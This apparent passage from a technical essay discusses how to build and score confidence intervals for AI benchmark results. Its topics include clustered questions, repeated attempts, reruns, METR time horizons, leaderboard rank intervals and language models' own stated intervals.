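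Splitting a benchmark at random into two halves can cause this by accident, since questions on the same passage will usually end up in both. Qiu at first made a subtler version of this mistake with GSM-Symbolic, whose templates at different difficulty levels all derive from the same 100 original questions. Splitting the templates separately at each level put most of the pilot's original questions into the test data too. Splitting by original question instead hardly changed the results for the pass rate, but worsened those for pass@16, a harder measure. Any benchmark made by altering existing questions carries the same risk.

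### Coding tasks from a few repositories

Clusters matter less in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real software problems from 12 Python repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 submissions, each with one attempt per task. The target for each submission was its pass rate on all 500 tasks, and each draw contained 40 tasks. For the median submission, differences between repositories explained only 3.4% of the variance.

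To predict how much concentrating the tasks would increase the spread, Qiu used the standard formula from survey sampling. For t sources out of T, with v problems out of N from each, it is

variance = (1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − v/N) × W/(tv) + A/(tv),

where B is the variance between sources, W the variance between problems from one source, and A the noise from the attempts. The terms in brackets are finite-population corrections. If the evaluator includes every source, t equals T and the first part disappears, because no differences between sources are left to chance. Estimates of B and W from ten randomly chosen submissions gave these predictions for the others. The ratios compare each design with 40 tasks drawn at random.

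| Design | Predicted ratio of standard deviations | Measured ratio | Coverage of the repository bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.13 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.27 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0% |

The first ratio is below 1 because only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so samples of eight vary little. Without the finite-population corrections, the predictions would have been 25–35% too high. On GSM-Symbolic, omitting the corrections made the predictions 13–21% too low, because it overstated the spread of the comparison design with 100 templates.

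Resampling whole repositories fails badly when there are only one or two. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval shrinks to a point and never contains the target. The i.i.d. interval has 83% coverage in that design, and widening it with the ρ from earlier submissions raises its coverage to 94–95%. Three earlier submissions predicted the spread nearly as well as ten, and their results are already public.

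The clustering here would barely affect the interval score. An interval that is too narrow by a factor of 1.25 has an expected score only about 10% above the best possible, while the ten-template intervals have an expected score more than double the best possible. Concentrating the tasks also changes the average pass rate, and neither correction addresses this. When Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection regardless of its size, the average pass rate came out 3 to 4 points below the target.

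These results apply to samples from the 500 tasks. If the target were the expected pass rate on tasks from Python repositories in general, even the small ρ would matter, because the clusters are large. One repository supplies 46% of the tasks, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a study of coding agents. With ρ = 0.034, we calculate a design effect of at least 5 for the full benchmark, so the ordinary standard error would be too small by a factor of more than two. But twelve repositories of such unequal size are a weak basis for estimating the correct standard error, and *When Should an Agent Refresh?* resamples repositories only as a secondary check.

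### Where the pilot correction falls short

The widened intervals were less reliable for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. Their coverage was 85% with twenty templates and 76% with ten. The small size of the pilots may be one reason. Qiu's pilots gave estimates of ρ for this measure from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions they contained, and using 24 original questions instead of 15 raised the coverage to 88% and 82%, respectively. The formula might also leave out something that matters more for pass@16 than for the average pass rate. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

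A correction can also work for the wrong reason. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no record of shared sources, so Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw consisted of all problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the i.i.d. interval had 58% coverage, and widening it raised coverage to 95%. The scores varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others, so this improvement isn't evidence of clustering. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the i.i.d. interval had 99% coverage without any correction. An evaluator should therefore fix the mix of topics and difficulty, then group questions by something that would change in another version of the benchmark, such as the passages or templates.

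The GSM-Symbolic results come from a single small model, and ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench submissions, ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073, so Qiu's predictions there are accurate for a typical submission but not for every one. A special pilot can also take more attempts than it saves. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 attempts, while a full evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate. With ten templates available, she would gain more from writing new templates than from adding variants, because at ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only 2%.

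### Repeated attempts counted as separate questions

Evaluators often run a model several times on each question, and some then treat every attempt as a separate data point, even though the attempts at one question form a cluster. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this clustering with 16 models, 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode and five attempts per problem. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts for 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, which is coincidentally the same as for GSM-Symbolic templates.

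Pooling the 495 attempts gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same 99 problems. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled intervals had 60–72% coverage for new problems and almost 100% for the same problems. With intervals that accounted for repeated attempts at the same problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

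The interval score can show that pooling suits neither target. Zhou and colleagues give three intervals for GPT-4.1. If we assume that errors are normal and that each of the two specialised intervals has the right width for its target, the expected scores are as follows.

| Interval for GPT-4.1 | Width (points) | Score if the target is new problems | Score if the target is the same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
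| Designed for the same problems | 4.1 | 84 | 4.9 |
| Pooled attempts | 8.6 | 44 | 8.6 |
| Designed for new problems | 18.2 | 22 | 18.2 |

The pooled interval comes second in both columns. Someone who compared it only with the wrong specialised interval would think the pooled interval was better.

If the target is performance on new problems, more attempts per problem make pooling worse, because the pooled interval keeps shrinking. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data for 20 tasks whose pass rates range evenly from 0% to 100%. With 20 attempts per task, the pooled standard error was 2.5 points, while the correct one was 7.3. For the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's correct interval by only 14% compared with a single attempt.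 They used a setting that makes the models' answers less random than in many other tests, so repeated attempts may narrow the interval more elsewhere.

Agents work through a task in many steps, so their results may vary more from one attempt to the next. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. They found that ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it passed only 6.6%.

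The paper by Mustahsan and colleagues also makes this mistake in one formula, which divides the variance by the total number of attempts as if all were independent. A later formula correctly separates the variance between questions from the variance between attempts. GPT-5 passed 44.2% of attempts on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. With 64 attempts per question, the first formula gives an interval of ±2.4 points, but the paper reports an interval from 28.1% to 60.4%, or about ±16 points. At the estimated ρ of 0.63, the 1,664 attempts provide about as much information as 41 independent ones.

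Papers still differ in whether they resample whole tasks or individual attempts. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a ρ of 0.48 in a pilot and therefore resamples whole tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) has four attempts at each of seven tasks with ambiguous rules, and its bootstrap resamples the 28 attempts individually. If ρ were 0.48 there too, the standard error for tasks of this kind would be too small by a factor of about 1.6. For a rerun on the same tasks, pooling the attempts makes the standard error too large. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight attempts at 65% of 128 tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the binomial formula.

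The same problem affects AI models that grade answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item, the effective number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many times the model rates the item. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand ratings of one item are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

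### Clusters on several levels, and clusters without labels

Benchmark results can be clustered at more than one level, with attempts grouped by task and tasks grouped into families. METR's 228 software tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, and METR ran most models several times on each task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results and found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Part of the excess must arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian treat the 79 families as the independent units when calculating confidence intervals for differences between their statistical models.

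Attempts may not be independent, even after allowing for a task's difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that attempts launched in one batch share infrastructure, so a temporary fault could make several fail together. Comparing attempts from different batches avoids this problem if the batches are independent. An interval that clusters attempts by task would not account for a fault that affected many tasks in one batch.

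Many benchmarks don't record which questions are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden groups by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping questions with similar lists. They found some tendency to cluster in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. They also tested two small models on four sets of prompts designed to attack AI systems, and concluded that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

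In these tests, the groups helped to predict the models' results on prompts left out of the analysis, though similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results. On one set of prompts, the interval that Llewellyn and colleagues calculate runs from 24% to 28%, while the ordinary interval runs from 22% to 40%. A correction for dependence would normally widen the interval, but theirs is narrower because it averages over the groups already in the benchmark and doesn't allow for a different draw of groups. It would probably score well against a rerun on the same prompts, but could score badly against prompts that use new kinds of attack.

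## Scoring error bars against later results

Scoring an error bar exactly requires the true pass rate. Researchers know it in simulations, and they effectively know it when they draw small benchmarks from a large pool of questions. An evaluator who has run one benchmark on a new model doesn't know it, so she has to score her error bar against a later result. That could be a rerun, the score on the full benchmark after a test on part of it, a score on newly written questions, or another evaluator's result. Each of these may share some of the errors in her own result, and the interval score can't detect shared errors.

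### Which errors the two results share

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) names the two sources of noise that Miller separates. Prediction noise comes from variation in the model's answers, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Wang also counts the effects of prompt format and answer extraction as prediction noise.

| Outcome | Data noise | Prediction noise | Why the two results differ |
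|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same questions | Shared | New | Randomness of the answers |
| Full benchmark after a subsample | Partly shared | Partly shared if the evaluator reuses her answers | Questions outside the subsample |
| Newly written questions | New, if they come from fresh clusters | New | Both kinds of noise, plus any change in difficulty |
| Another evaluator's result on the same questions | Shared | New | Randomness of the answers and differences in set-up |

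Scoring an error bar against a rerun of the same questions can make a useless error bar look perfect. Wang gives the example of a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and always gives the same answers. The standard error is 5 points, which reflects how much the score would vary with a different set of 100 questions. But every rerun gives 50 again, so the interval from 50 to 50 has an interval score of zero, while the correct 95% confidence interval, from 40 to 60, gets a worse score of about 20.

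Wang makes the same criticism of training curves, which show a model's score on the same questions at successive points in training. The wobble in the curve reflects only prediction noise, so a developer who judges her uncertainty from it ignores the data noise.

How much a rerun varies also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the interval that scores best against a rerun, but it doesn't make the evaluator more certain how the model would do on other questions.

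*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website for Wang's paper, lists a total standard error of 2.2 points and a data standard error of 1.8 for SWE-bench Verified. The prediction noise is then √(2.2² − 1.8²), or about 1.3 points, and the difference between two runs on the same tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8. The usual 95% interval extends 4.3 points on each side, so it would contain the score of a rerun on the same tasks about 98% of the time, but the score on 500 new tasks only 83% of the time. The website doesn't correct for the clustering of tasks by repository, so neither percentage accounts for it.

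A rerun is a much better test for the difference between two models. If both models attempt the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of the data noise cancels out. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. Data noise alone would give a standard error of 0.22 points, so it accounts for about 1% of the variance, and rerunning both models includes nearly all the noise in the difference. This works best for similar models. For different finished models on MATH-500, Wang found that the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error, so data noise could account for up to a fifth of the variance.

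Scoring an interval against another evaluator's result brings in differences in set-up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that randomness in the answers can change a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, while different evaluation software can change it by more than 5. If the other result falls outside the interval, the interval score doesn't show whether the original evaluator's standard error was too small or the other evaluator used a different prompt. Better sampling formulas would fix the standard error, but she can only learn about set-up effects by varying the set-up. Wrong answers in the answer key and training on leaked questions affect both evaluators alike, so their results can agree and both be wrong.

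### When the outcome is as noisy as the first result

Suppose the second result is independent of the first and equally noisy, like the score on 100 fresh questions in the running example. The usual 95% interval contains such a result only 83% of the time. The gap between the two results has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the usual interval's expected score, from the table in the second section, is 5.80 × √2, or 8.2 standard errors. Making the interval √2 times wider raises its coverage of the second result to 95% and lowers its expected score to 4.68 × √2, or 6.6 standard errors. An evaluator who tunes her error bars to this comparison will therefore report prediction intervals. If she calls them 95% confidence intervals, she overstates her uncertainty, because they contain the expected pass rate 99.4% of the time.

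The problem shrinks if the second test is larger. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a first test of 100 independent questions with a standard error of 4 points, as in the running example.

| Outcome | Standard deviation of the gap | Coverage of the usual interval | Expected score of the usual interval | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 4.0 | 95% | 18.7 | 18.7 |
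| 100 fresh questions | 5.7 | 83% | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| 400 fresh questions | 4.5 | 92% | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| 1,000 fresh questions | 4.2 | 94% | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| All 200 questions, including the first 100 | 2.8 | 99.4% | 15.9 | 13.2 |

If the second test has 1,000 fresh questions, the confidence interval is almost the best interval to report. But a second test that large estimates the pass rate far better than the first, so an evaluator would run it only to check a method she intends to use again.

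The last row has the opposite problem. If the evaluator tests half of a 200-question benchmark and then the rest, the full score is the average of the two halves' scores, so the first half's score is exactly half as far from the full score as from the second half's. The usual interval is √2 times too narrow for the second half's score but √2 times too wide for the full score, because the full score counts the first 100 answers again. More generally, if she tests n of N questions and includes those answers in the full score, the gap between her first score and the full score has a standard deviation of √(1 − n/N) standard errors. For a small subsample of a large benchmark, this is close to 1, so the full score is a good stand-in for the pass rate on all questions of that kind, provided the benchmark itself has enough clusters.

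### Correcting for a noisy outcome

Forecasters in other fields also have to score their forecasts against imperfect measurements. In 2011, the economist Andrew Patton studied which rules still rank forecasts of market volatility correctly when they are scored against a noisy but unbiased estimate of that volatility. Squared error does, because the expected squared distance from the noisy estimate is the squared distance from the truth plus the variance of the noise, which is the same for every forecast. The interval score lacks this property, as the last table shows.

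Christopher Ferro pointed out in 2017 that proper scores computed from noisy observations favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. He proposed corrected scores, whose average over the observation error equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. No such correction exists for the interval score when the noise is normal, because averaging any function over normal noise gives a smooth curve, whereas the interval score, as a function of the outcome, has a sharp corner at each end of the interval.

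A simpler remedy is to widen the interval before scoring it. If the second result has a known standard error, we can square the 95% half-widths of both results, add them, and take the square root. In the running example, both half-widths are 7.8 points, so the combined half-width is √(7.8² + 7.8²), or about 11 points. The evaluator still publishes the original confidence interval, and she gets the best expected score when its width is correct.

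The widening makes the test less sensitive, because it adds the same variance to good and bad intervals. An error bar with half the right width has an expected score 90% worse than the correct one when both are scored against the true pass rate. If we widen both and score them against an equally noisy second result, the difference is only 11%, and the evaluator would need many pairs of results to detect it. The method also relies on a correct standard error for the second result. If she calculates both standard errors with a formula that ignores clusters, the combined interval will be too narrow, and she can at least tell from the score that one of them is wrong.

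### Predicting scores that someone has already measured

These difficulties disappear if the interval was always meant to contain a published score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. It converts percentages to log-odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and describes each model and benchmark with an overall level and two other numbers. When they tested it on scores they had withheld, half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores.

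The intervals were tested on the 23 benchmarks with scores for at least 30 models. On each benchmark, BenchPress was given between 5 and 20 scores and predicted the same ten hidden scores. A conformal method then set the width of each benchmark's 80% interval using the prediction errors on the other benchmarks.

| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Coverage of the 80% interval | Median width (points) |
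|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The intervals become narrower as BenchPress gets more data, with no loss of coverage. Most of the narrowing comes from the first few additional scores. The conformal method chooses the width that gives about 80% coverage on similar benchmarks, which makes the coverage less impressive. The coverage does show that errors on one benchmark are a good guide to errors on the others, at least on average.

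Zeng and Papailiopoulos report coverage and width separately and don't use the interval score. Neither figure measures how far results fall outside the intervals. If the errors were normally distributed, the penalties for misses would add 37% to the width, giving an expected interval score of about 44 points with 5 known benchmark scores and 32 with 20. But with 5 known scores, the half-width is 2.8 times the median error, compared with 1.9 for a normal distribution. This suggests that a few predictions are very wrong, so the actual interval scores are probably worse than these estimates.

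A proper score would also help in choosing between ways of setting the width. The paper compares a method based on disagreement between several predictors, one based on how much data supports the prediction, and a hybrid of the two. At the 80% level, the disagreement method gives the narrowest intervals on average (19.4 points, against 19.6 for the hybrid), but at 90% and 95% the hybrid does. These averages don't show whether the less accurate predictions get the wider intervals. There is some evidence that they do under the hybrid, because the median error falls to 1.8 points among the fifth of predictions it rates as most reliable.

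These tests compare each interval with a published score, obtained with whatever prompt and software its source used. Intervals that contain 80% of published scores are useful to a developer who wants to know roughly what a test would show before paying for it. They include set-up effects that a binomial standard error ignores, but they give little information about the model's expected pass rate under one fixed set-up. The intervals may also do worse for new models. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model and 4.8 with five. They tested only point predictions this way.

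### Intervals for a model's rank

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, predict where a model will rank on a new task. For each existing task, they test every pair of models for a significant difference. A model's rank interval on that task includes every position except those that would put it above a significantly better model or below a significantly worse one. Its prediction interval for a new task from the same distribution runs from a low quantile of the lower ends of these intervals across tasks to a high quantile of the upper ends.

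They tried this on 15 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 47 subjects to build the intervals and the other 10, chosen at random, to test them. The intervals allow a 5% error rate within each subject and 50% between subjects, so the guaranteed coverage is 45%. The intervals for all 15 models reached that level.

Nobody knows a model's true rank on the ten held-out subjects either, so Neuhof and Benjamini counted a success only if the model's whole confidence interval for a held-out subject fell inside the prediction interval. This test is stricter than necessary, since the true rank may lie inside the prediction interval even when part of the confidence interval doesn't. It also makes the result depend on how well the held-out subject separates the models. In abstract algebra, for example, the models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so a narrow prediction interval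 will fail even if it contains the true rank.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the true ranks are known. In one setting with ten models and 20 tasks, intervals designed for at least about 50% coverage contained the true rank on new tasks 82% of the time, with an average width of 2.0 positions. A cruder method, which takes the lowest and highest rank from any task, had 98% coverage and a width of 4.4. Neuhof and Benjamini compare coverage and width separately and, like Zeng and Papailiopoulos, don't use a proper score. The interval score for a 50% interval is its width plus 4 for each position by which it misses the true rank. We calculate that the narrower intervals would score better unless their misses averaged more than about 3.5 positions. That is unlikely, because the wider intervals extend only about 1.2 positions further on each side and contain nearly every rank.

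They also point out that more questions per task may not narrow the prediction interval, because the scores of a model that is good at history and bad at algebra will still vary between subjects.

### Time horizons: old intervals and new estimates

Some measures of capability have no direct outcome. METR's 50% time horizon, for example, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length and finds where it crosses 50%. To get a confidence interval, it resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. It does this separately for each model, as it explains in a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

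In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and moved to different evaluation software. The announcement (METR, 2026) lists old and new estimates for seven models, so we treat the new estimates as outcomes for the old 95% intervals. Since horizons range from minutes to hours, we score the intervals on a logarithmic scale, in doublings. An interval from 4 to 16 minutes is two doublings wide, and a miss by one doubling adds 40 to the score.

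| Model | Old estimate and interval (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Interval score (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | 8.1 |
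| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Six of the seven old intervals contain the new estimate. The exception is a version of GPT-4, whose new horizon is 0.15 doublings below its interval. That small miss adds a penalty of 6.1, which gives GPT-4 the worst score in the table. If the scores were computed in minutes instead of doublings, Claude Opus 4.5 would have the worst score by far, because its interval is more than 19 hours wide.

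The average score is 3.0 doublings. If METR had made all the intervals half as wide on this scale, three would have missed the later result and the average would have been 6.1. Making them 14% wider would have been just enough to include GPT-4's later result and would have lowered the average to 2.4. So the old intervals were clearly not far too wide for this comparison, but seven cases are too few to say more about the right width.

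The new estimates are also far from independent of the old ones, because METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, though it changed the description or the human time for 53 of them. If the horizon were a simple average over tasks, and ignoring the noise from new attempts, we calculate that a correct 95% interval would contain the new estimate 99.8% of the time when all 155 tasks count as shared, or about 97% when the 53 updated tasks count as new. Six out of seven is therefore a weaker result than it would be with an entirely new set of tasks. METR makes a similar point about the growth of horizons since 2023. Its new estimate of the doubling time, 131 days, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with entirely new tasks.

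The miss may have come from a change in what METR was measuring. Estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell and those for all five newer models rose, which random noise in separate estimates would be unlikely to produce. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement. Nguyen and Fithian offer another possible reason for the large changes in GPT-4's estimates. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so in that range a slight change in a model's success rate can move its horizon a long way.

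METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, which is close to a rerun. All five new estimates fell inside the old intervals. They typically differed from the old estimates by a factor of about 1.3, while the intervals extended about a factor of two or more on each side. METR notes that the intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also allow for a different choice of tasks. Even so, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher average success rates with the old software.

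### Errors that a new estimate can't reveal

Old and new horizons share most of their human task times, and these are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks with only estimated times. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the old and new estimates together, so comparing them could not reveal it. The risk is greatest for long tasks, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new set have a measured human time.

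The outcome can also become too uncertain to use. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that its error bars used to extend about a factor of two in each direction, but widened as the best models began to solve most of the tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

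This makes it hard to score forecasts of the horizon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, was about 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had since estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains her entire forecast interval. If the year-end estimate is just as uncertain, her forecast could score anywhere from 1.4 doublings, if the true horizon is between 15 and 40 hours, to 8.9, if it is 5.3 hours.

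### Ratings and indices without a fixed scale

Model ratings based on human preferences raise a different difficulty, because only the differences between ratings affect which model is predicted to win. On Arena, people compare answers from two models, and a statistical model turns the results into ratings. Neuhof and Benjamini used one set of these comparisons to calculate a rating of 1,126 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an interval from 1,120 to 1,133. If a later analysis added 20 points to every model's rating, the predictions would stay the same, but Gemini's rating would be 1,146, well outside its old interval. An evaluator should instead score intervals for the difference between two models' ratings, or for the share of later comparisons that one of them wins.

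The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Nguyen and Fithian note that it has no external unit comparable to human task time. Before checking an old interval against a new version of the index, someone has to put both versions on the same scale, for instance by fixing the values of two reference models. Errors in those values then affect every comparison.

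Another approach is to score predictions that can be checked against observed results. Nguyen and Fithian did this for time horizons by repeatedly fitting the curves to four fifths of the data and using them to predict whether models would succeed in the remaining fifth. They compared methods under several proper scoring rules for probabilities. Giving all models' curves the same slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures, and Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves did better still.

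These tests assess the predicted chances of success, not the confidence intervals around the horizons. But a confidence interval for a horizon implies a range of success rates on tasks of a given length. If METR drew new task families, it could turn that range into a prediction interval for the model's success rate on the new tasks, then score the interval against the observed rate.

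## Lessons from forecasting: averaging, sample size and incentives

Weather forecasters and epidemiologists score their intervals against outcomes that anyone can look up, such as air pressure or weekly deaths. They have run into several problems that evaluators would also face if they used the interval score to rank error bars on benchmark results.

### Why the best-scoring weather intervals missed too often

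Gneiting and Raftery also tested intervals on the pressure records from the second section. They centred each interval on the average of the five weather-model runs, assumed a normal distribution and again multiplied the spread of the runs by a fixed factor. The factor that gave the nominal coverage was larger than the one that gave the best average interval score.

| Interval | Factor with nominal coverage | Factor with the best score |
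|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 1.72 |

With a factor of 1.72, the 90% intervals are 18% narrower than they need to be for 90% coverage. This is consistent with the proof that the score is proper, which shows only that, on any given day, no interval has a better expected score than the one between that day's true quantiles. Those intervals weren't among the options here, because the same factor had to be used every day.

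Stretching every 90% interval by 1% of its width, half at each end, adds 1% of the total width to the total score. It also shortens the distance of each miss by 0.5% of that interval's width, which lowers the score by 10% of that width because the penalty is 20 per unit of distance. At the best factor these two effects balance, so the intervals that miss make up 10% of the total width. If narrow intervals miss more often than wide ones, more than 10% of all intervals must then miss. For example, if half of the intervals are 10 units wide and miss 19% of the time, and the other half are 30 units wide and miss 7% of the time, the intervals that miss make up exactly 10% of the total width, but coverage is only 87%.

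Narrow intervals probably did miss more often in the weather data, because five runs sometimes agree by chance. Gneiting and Raftery mention a number of cases where the spread "implodes". In the third section, a 92% interval scored better than an exact 95% one for the same reason, because the standard error was estimated from only five values. If the five runs were independent draws, the same calculation would put the best-scoring factor below the factor that gives nominal coverage, by 15% for 90% intervals and 12% for 50% intervals. The actual gaps were 18% and 12%, so chance agreement between runs could explain nearly all of the effect.

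A gap between the two factors is therefore a sign that no single factor can repair the intervals. An evaluator who widens her error bars on all benchmarks by the same factor should check whether the narrow bars miss more often than the wide ones.

### Intervals stated by language models

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) also used the interval score to test how well three small language models estimate their own uncertainty. The models gave intervals in whole powers of ten for estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 questions for adjusting the intervals and 500 for testing them. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

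They tried two remedies. One was a conformal method, which moves both ends of every interval outwards by the same amount, chosen to give the right coverage on the first 500 questions. The other ignored the model's stated interval and built a new one from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model they could test with both. A score of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten.

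| Nominal level | Coverage as stated | Coverage from probabilities | Score as stated | Score from probabilities | Score after conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The model's stated 99% intervals contain the true value hardly more often than its stated 90% intervals. The penalty for a miss is ten times as large at the 99% level, which is why the conformal adjustment helps most there. Averaged over the three models, the adjustment lowered the score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level.

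At the 90% level, the intervals from probabilities have much better coverage than the stated ones but a worse score. They must be so much wider that the extra width outweighs the reduction in the penalty for misses. Coverage alone would make them look like an improvement.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used real forecasts instead of puzzles. Qin and Andriushchenko took 1,000 questions with numerical answers from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals and let them search about 320,000 articles published before September 2025. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

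They also calculated the interval score on a logarithmic scale, and it ranked the models somewhat differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly because its intervals were wide and still missed 32% of the answers.

Another of their experiments is relevant to unlabelled error bars. When they asked for an interval without giving a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Claude Opus 4.6's results worsened by similar amounts. They scored these intervals as 90% intervals too, although the models hadn't been told to aim for 90%.

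### Larger benchmarks get better scores

An interval score depends on both the quality of the interval and how hard the outcome is to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. Weather is harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others, and a pass rate is harder to estimate from a small benchmark than from a large one.

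For a model with a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 independent questions and 1.26 points with 1,000. A correct 95% interval then has an expected score of 18.7 points on the small benchmark. An error bar half the correct width on the large benchmark has a better expected score, 11.2 points. If evaluation reports were ranked by their raw interval scores, the report with the too-narrow error bar would usually rank higher because its benchmark has ten times as many questions.

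The remedy is to compare methods instead of reports. With question-by-question results, one researcher can calculate every type of error bar from the same data and score them all against the same outcome, so the difficulty of the benchmark is the same for every method.

When forecasters can't do this, they often use a skill score, which compares a forecast with a simple reference, such as the historical average. For a score where zero is perfect, the usual formula is

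skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score)/(reference's average score).

*FinBench* (2026) tests AI agents on financial forecasts. It scores 80% intervals with the interval score and reports skill scores for each forecast against simple baselines.

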